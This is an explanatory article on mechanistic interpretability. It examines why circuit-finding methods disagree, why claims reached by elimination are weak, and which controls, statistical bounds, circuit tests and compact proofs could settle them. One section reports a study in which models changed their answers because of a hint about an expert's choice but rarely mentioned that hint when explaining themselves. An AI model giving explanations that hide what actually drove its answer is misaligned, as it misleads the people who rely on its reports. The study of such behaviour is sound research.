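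A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and the layers most involved. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. When every analyst had to use the same measure of success, the disagreement rate was still 59.4%.

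Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone disagreed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random sets of edges. So the methods do better than chance, but are less consistent than an auditor would want.

To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked which sentences each one got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, hardly more than expected from two unrelated circuits of the same accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't different descriptions of one mechanism.

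This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the circuits could barely do the task. A third had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits that are almost guessing will agree only by chance, whatever they have in common. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger, more accurate circuits, which is stronger evidence because it means they failed on different sentences. But a circuit's failures depend partly on what the search removed, so two circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different sentences.

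Mahale's result doesn't directly contradict that of Bayat Makou and colleagues. They used one search method and changed the words, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and used a different task. These results are mainly evidence of ambiguity in the method, and they can't show how many separate mechanisms GPT-2 small contains.

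Researchers need a standard for when two mechanisms count as the same before they can settle how many there are. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes one for comparing models. The method is to make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its variants than to those of a second model. If the second model's activations are at least as similar, the two models probably work the same way.

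The test separated six hand-built algorithms for recognising permutations. On indirect object identification, its similarity score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits. However, the method needs a circuit to start from, and if that circuit omits an important component, some variants may not work like the original.

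### Leaving a component out doesn't rule it out

As the majority-vote example showed, a circuit that works without head 9.9 doesn't rule that head out. In Chen and colleagues' 20 searches, all but 11 of the 7,382 edges were missing from at least one working circuit. If that were enough to rule out an edge, a researcher could rule out nearly all of them and attribute the task to the remaining 11.

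An edge's inclusion in a circuit doesn't prove that it has a role either, since a search may have kept the edge only because of the order in which the alternatives were considered. The claim that head 9.9 copies names rests on Wang and colleagues' measurements of what the head does to a name, so finding other circuits without that head wouldn't refute it. Finding them would refute the claim that nothing else copies names, but only if something in one of those circuits copies them. The three-edge path through head 10.7 probably doesn't copy names, though it would still be a rival explanation of how the model could prefer Mary to John.

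## What evidence would settle a claim reached by elimination?

Suppose a researcher gives a small model like GPT-2 the prompt "Of 37 and 52, the larger is", and the model answers correctly. The researcher concludes that MLP layer 6 must compare the two numbers, since no attention head could. This kind of reasoning is common. Comparing numbers takes a nonlinear calculation, and people usually attribute nonlinear calculations to MLPs.

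This argument has gaps that can be found without an experiment. Ruling out the heads would leave twelve MLP layers, so the researcher needs separate evidence against the other eleven. The claim that no head could do the job is also false. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 52 would get roughly 100 million times as much attention as 37. Such a model picks the larger number without a separate step to compare the two.

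The researcher can therefore claim only that no head in this particular model does the comparing. The tests from earlier sections could produce several kinds of result:

| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give layer 6 the output it has on another pair of numbers | The model picks the wrong number when the other pair has its larger number in the other position | The choice never changes, even when later components can't compensate | The choice changes only if the researcher uses zeros instead |
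| Remove layer 6, then test the other components again | No other component becomes important | A head or another layer takes over the comparison | Another component matters more than before, for unknown reasons |
| Restore layer 6's normal output in a run that gives the wrong answer | The right answer returns | Nothing changes, even when the researcher also restores the components it works with | The right answer returns, but restoring an earlier layer does the same |
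| Causal scrubbing of everything outside the explanation | The model still picks the larger number | The model picks at random | The score is high, but a different explanation scores as well |

Even if every result supported the claim, the researcher would know only that the model relies on layer 6 to choose between the numbers. The layer could have this effect without comparing anything, for instance by passing on the result of an earlier comparison.

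### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues made this distinction central to the "logic of inference" that they proposed in November 2026. They recommend six questions, which researchers can revisit in any order. Applied to layer 6, they are:

- How much does the result depend on the way the researcher measured it?
- Is a whole MLP layer the right thing to study, or would a few neurons or several layers together explain more?
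- Does the model use the information that the layer carries?
- What operation does the layer perform on it?
- How does this operation depend on what other components do?
- Does the explanation still hold under other conditions, such as in another training run?

Changing a component and observing a change in the output answers the third question but not the fourth, because the effect also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently destroying the region disrupts it only temporarily. Suddenly silencing the region disturbs other circuits, which can work without it once they have had time to recover.

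To establish a role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation and predict from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. This advice is sensible, and many claims reached by elimination lack such predictions. But the proposal is conceptual. They include no new experiments and don't say how much evidence is enough to move from one question to the next.

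### Predicting the new answer

*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this advice by scoring methods with the interchange interventions of causal abstraction. For example, given "17+25=", a model should carry a one and answer 42. If researchers replace the activations thought to record the carry with those from "30+47=", which needs no carry, the answer should change to 32.

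The researcher could do the same with layer 6, copying its output from "Of 81 and 24, the larger is" into the run on 37 and 52:

| New answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 37 | Layer 6's output indicates which position holds the larger number, as the claim predicts |
| 81 | The output carries the larger number itself, so the layer may be copying an answer that earlier components worked out |
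| 52 | The output doesn't affect the choice, or other components compensate |
| Anything else | The new activation disrupted the model |

As a check, copying the output from "Of 64 and 91, the larger is" should leave the answer at 52, because the larger number is again second.

An answer of 37 would still not show that layer 6 made the comparison, since it might have received the result from an earlier component. Path patching could settle this, but a probe couldn't, because a probe with access to both numbers can compare them itself. If the researcher knows which head brings the first number to the last position, they can change only the signal that layer 6 receives from this head, replacing 37 with each number from 10 to 99 in turn. This leaves the result of any earlier comparison unchanged. If layer 6 makes the comparison, its output should switch from favouring the second number, 52,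 to favouring the first as the new number passes 52. If the second number is changed to 70, the switch should move to 70, whereas a layer that simply favoured large numbers would respond in the same way whatever the second number was.

A switch that follows the second number would be strong evidence for the role. The absence of a switch would cast doubt on the claim but not refute it, because the first number might also reach layer 6 through other heads.

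Mueller and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. They use only prompts that the model gets right without intervention, so even a perfect score leaves the model's mistakes unexplained. The score also depends on how researchers chose the activations to replace. Some methods learn directions by adjusting them until the model gives the predicted answers, so the researcher has to check the result on new numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods with nonlinear functions located variables much better than earlier ones. However, a flexible enough function might do part of the comparison itself, as a nonlinear probe can.

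### Would something else have passed the same test?

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that researchers compare every positive result with a control that keeps the procedure the same but removes the information in question. Three common kinds of evidence need different controls, which for layer 6 might look like this:

| Evidence | Unwanted explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
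| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for producing any answer | Other components of the same kind, from the same layers and of similar general importance |
| Copying layer 6's output changes the answer | Any foreign activation would change it | The layer's output from a prompt where the same position holds the larger number |
| A direction in layer 6 shows which number is larger | The model doesn't use that direction | A direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels "first" and "second" |

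To test the standard on a different problem, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that an expert favoured a certain wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation uses this hint about the expert's choice.

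Eftekharizadeh did preliminary work on Qwen3-1.7B with 35 questions and a different kind of hint. In that work, 24 of the model's 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as the control, which used random components of the same kinds from the same layers. This measurement used the model's prediction at a single position. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

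The random component probably scored high because the second measure responds to any component that matters for producing text, rather than because the component carried the hint. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a component carries the hint. Without the control, the finding that "this component reproduces the whole effect" would have looked like excellent evidence. The sample was small, and one component in one model can't show how common the problem is.

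Copying activations from the answer into the explanation moved the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. In a control, activations from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to misaligned token positions. With the positions aligned, the difference between the two hints was indistinguishable from zero.

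In Llama 3.2 3B, a direction predicted the hint almost perfectly, and erasing it had a small but reliable effect on the explanation. Erasing random directions with similar statistics didn't reproduce this effect, but erasing directions fitted to scrambled hints reproduced 61% to 76% of it. The scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, so this control isn't perfectly matched either.

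A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met Eftekharizadeh's preset criterion on one of two interventions. However, that intervention changed the model's activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one. A larger change could produce a larger effect whatever information it carried. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem, and did not change the criterion.

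Under this standard, a claim that fails a control has not been established, but it could still be true. A researcher therefore can't eliminate a head just because it fails the scrambled-label control, since the head might carry the comparison in a form that the test can't detect.

### How large an effect could the researcher have missed?

These tests concern layer 6 itself. To defend the "no attention head" part of the claim, the researcher also needs to know how large an effect an overlooked component could have. Testing every component separately is often impractical. For example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position on a 1,024-token prompt.

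A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It measures how steeply the output changes as each activation changes slightly, then multiplies this slope by the difference in that activation between two prompts. The estimate can be close to zero for a component with a large effect. For example, if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change to its query does almost nothing, but a large one might redirect the attention. The estimate can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate them.

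They therefore add a statistical check for components that AtP\* ranked low. It repeatedly picks a random subset of components, including each one with probability p, and replaces all their activations together with those from another prompt. The estimated effect of component n is

(average effect of subsets that include n) − (average effect of subsets that don't)

The same runs provide an estimate of every component's average effect. The researcher then chooses a threshold θ and uses Welch's t-test to check whether the data are inconsistent with a component having an average effect of at least θ. If they are inconsistent at the 99% level for every low-ranked component, the researcher can say with 99% confidence that none of them has an average effect that large. The smallest θ that meets this condition is the upper bound on their average effects.

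If the bound for all the heads were far below the effect of layer 6, it would support the claim that no head matters nearly as much. If the check found a head with a comparable effect, that head would be a serious alternative to layer 6. If the bound were as large as layer 6's effect, the researcher would need more samples.

The guarantee assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, and it covers only the effect of changing each component alone. In the OR network, where either A or B can supply the answer, disrupting A alone does nothing. Disrupting both lowers the output by 1, so the estimate for A is −p. If p is 0.05, that is only −0.05, even though A can supply the answer by itself. A low bound therefore can't rule out backups. Because it is an average over prompts, it also can't rule out a head that compares only certain numbers. The bound covers only the types of component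 the researcher listed. Kramár and colleagues tested neurons and the parts of attention heads, but not directions.

### Testing a circuit as a whole

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for whether a circuit has the properties people expect of it:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
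- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the intact model does.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added to it at random.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. The two from models that researchers had built by hand passed all three tests. Among the four found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The indirect object identification circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for comparing years, the closest real counterpart to the claim about layer 6. In the year-comparison task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

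The independence test is the most relevant one for elimination because it checks for information left outside the circuit. If a circuit built around layer 6 failed this test, that would count against the claim that nothing else compares the numbers, but layer 6 might still compare them. The circuit could also fail simply because both the full model and the model without the circuit do worse on unusual numbers.

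Passing a test is limited evidence that a circuit has a property, because each test assumes that the circuit has it and rejects this only if the data clearly contradict it. A circuit can therefore pass because there were too few prompts. Failing a strict test doesn't make a circuit worthless. Shi and colleagues found that all four circuits were very different from random parts of the model, and that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model.

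### Practising on models with a known mechanism

In GPT-2, nobody can look up whether a head really was irrelevant. Researchers can, however, train a model to use a mechanism they have chosen, then see whether their methods find it. Mueller and colleagues did this for indirect object identification and scored each method by the probability that it ranks a real connection above an irrelevant one:

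| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method, based on gradients | 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Exact patching measures the effect of each connection directly, but in an artificial model it tended to rank real connections below irrelevant ones. On GPT-2 small, however, it found the circuits that matched the model's behaviour most closely. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly on the artificial model because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each connection separately. This was only one artificial model, and the exact figures aren't very reliable because the random ranking, averaged over three attempts, missed its expected score of 0.5. Still, the result suggests that a method can find faithful circuits without finding the right connections. In the later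 competition, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

Finding a component is also easier than explaining it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 small circuits containing 163 components with known roles. They asked AI agents to form hypotheses about each circuit's components and test them by experiment. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles 79% of the time, while always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. When the agents described what each component did, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. Their first hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, broken code or questions they never resolved. Newer models may do better,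 but the gap between the two scores suggests that it is possible to label a component roughly correctly and still explain it wrongly.

The researcher could use this approach to check their own reasoning. They would train one model in which an MLP compares the numbers and another in which a head selects the larger one, as in Gross and colleagues' models. If elimination identified an MLP in both, the researcher would have no reason to trust its result for layer 6. With enough models, they could estimate the miss rate, which was made up in the earlier probability example. But the estimate would probably be too low, because the training method behind Khan and colleagues' circuits penalises contributions from outside the intended mechanism. This discourages the backups that make elimination unreliable in ordinary models.

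### Proving that the unexplained parts can't spoil the answer

All the tests described so far use samples of prompts and replacements. Gross and colleagues instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. For any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, they assume the values that would reduce accuracy most.

For their models that find the largest of four numbers, the simplest proof is to run all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but needs no understanding of the model. A shorter proof separates what the head attends to from what it copies, then shows that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size:

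| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate attention from copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation makes the proof millions of times shorter, but the guarantee weakens because the explanation isn't exactly true. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues used the same approach to get their guarantees for the card-rearranging networks.

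A short proof with a high guarantee would be very strong evidence that the explained mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour. It wouldn't show that the mechanism is the only one, since in the majority-vote example a proof based on any two components would guarantee perfect accuracy. A weak guarantee would leave the claim open. Small errors in different parts of a model may rarely line up in practice, but unless researchers can explain why they rarely do, they have to assume in the proof that the errors line up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the real errors were small. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

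### What do the tests cost?

| Test | Cost | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer after an intervention | A few runs per pair of prompts, plus training if the researcher has to search for a direction | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Scrambled-label control | Fitting a new direction and repeating the intervention for each scramble | Qwen3-8B |
| Bound on missed components | One run per random subset, and many subsets | Pythia 12B |
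| Equivalence, independence and minimality | Many runs of the circuit, the rest of the model and enlarged circuits | GPT-2 small |
| Known mechanisms | Training a new model for each mechanism | Small transformers |
| Compact proof | Little computing but a great deal of human work | One layer with one head |

Exact patching of every connection is already impractical for models of modest size. Mueller and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small and a small Qwen model, but not on Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. Compact proofs are much further from practical use. Gross and colleagues' models had neither MLPs nor layer normalisation, and a proof about layer 6 would have to handle both.

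Testing what layer 6 does takes about the same number of runs however many other components the model has, though each run takes more compute in a larger model. Ruling out the other components gets harder as their number grows, and much harder if they can work in combination. A researcher with limited resources should therefore first check whether layer 6's output switches when the first number passes the second, using scrambled and size-matched controls. If it does, the claim that layer 6 compares the numbers no longer depends on having ruled out every head.
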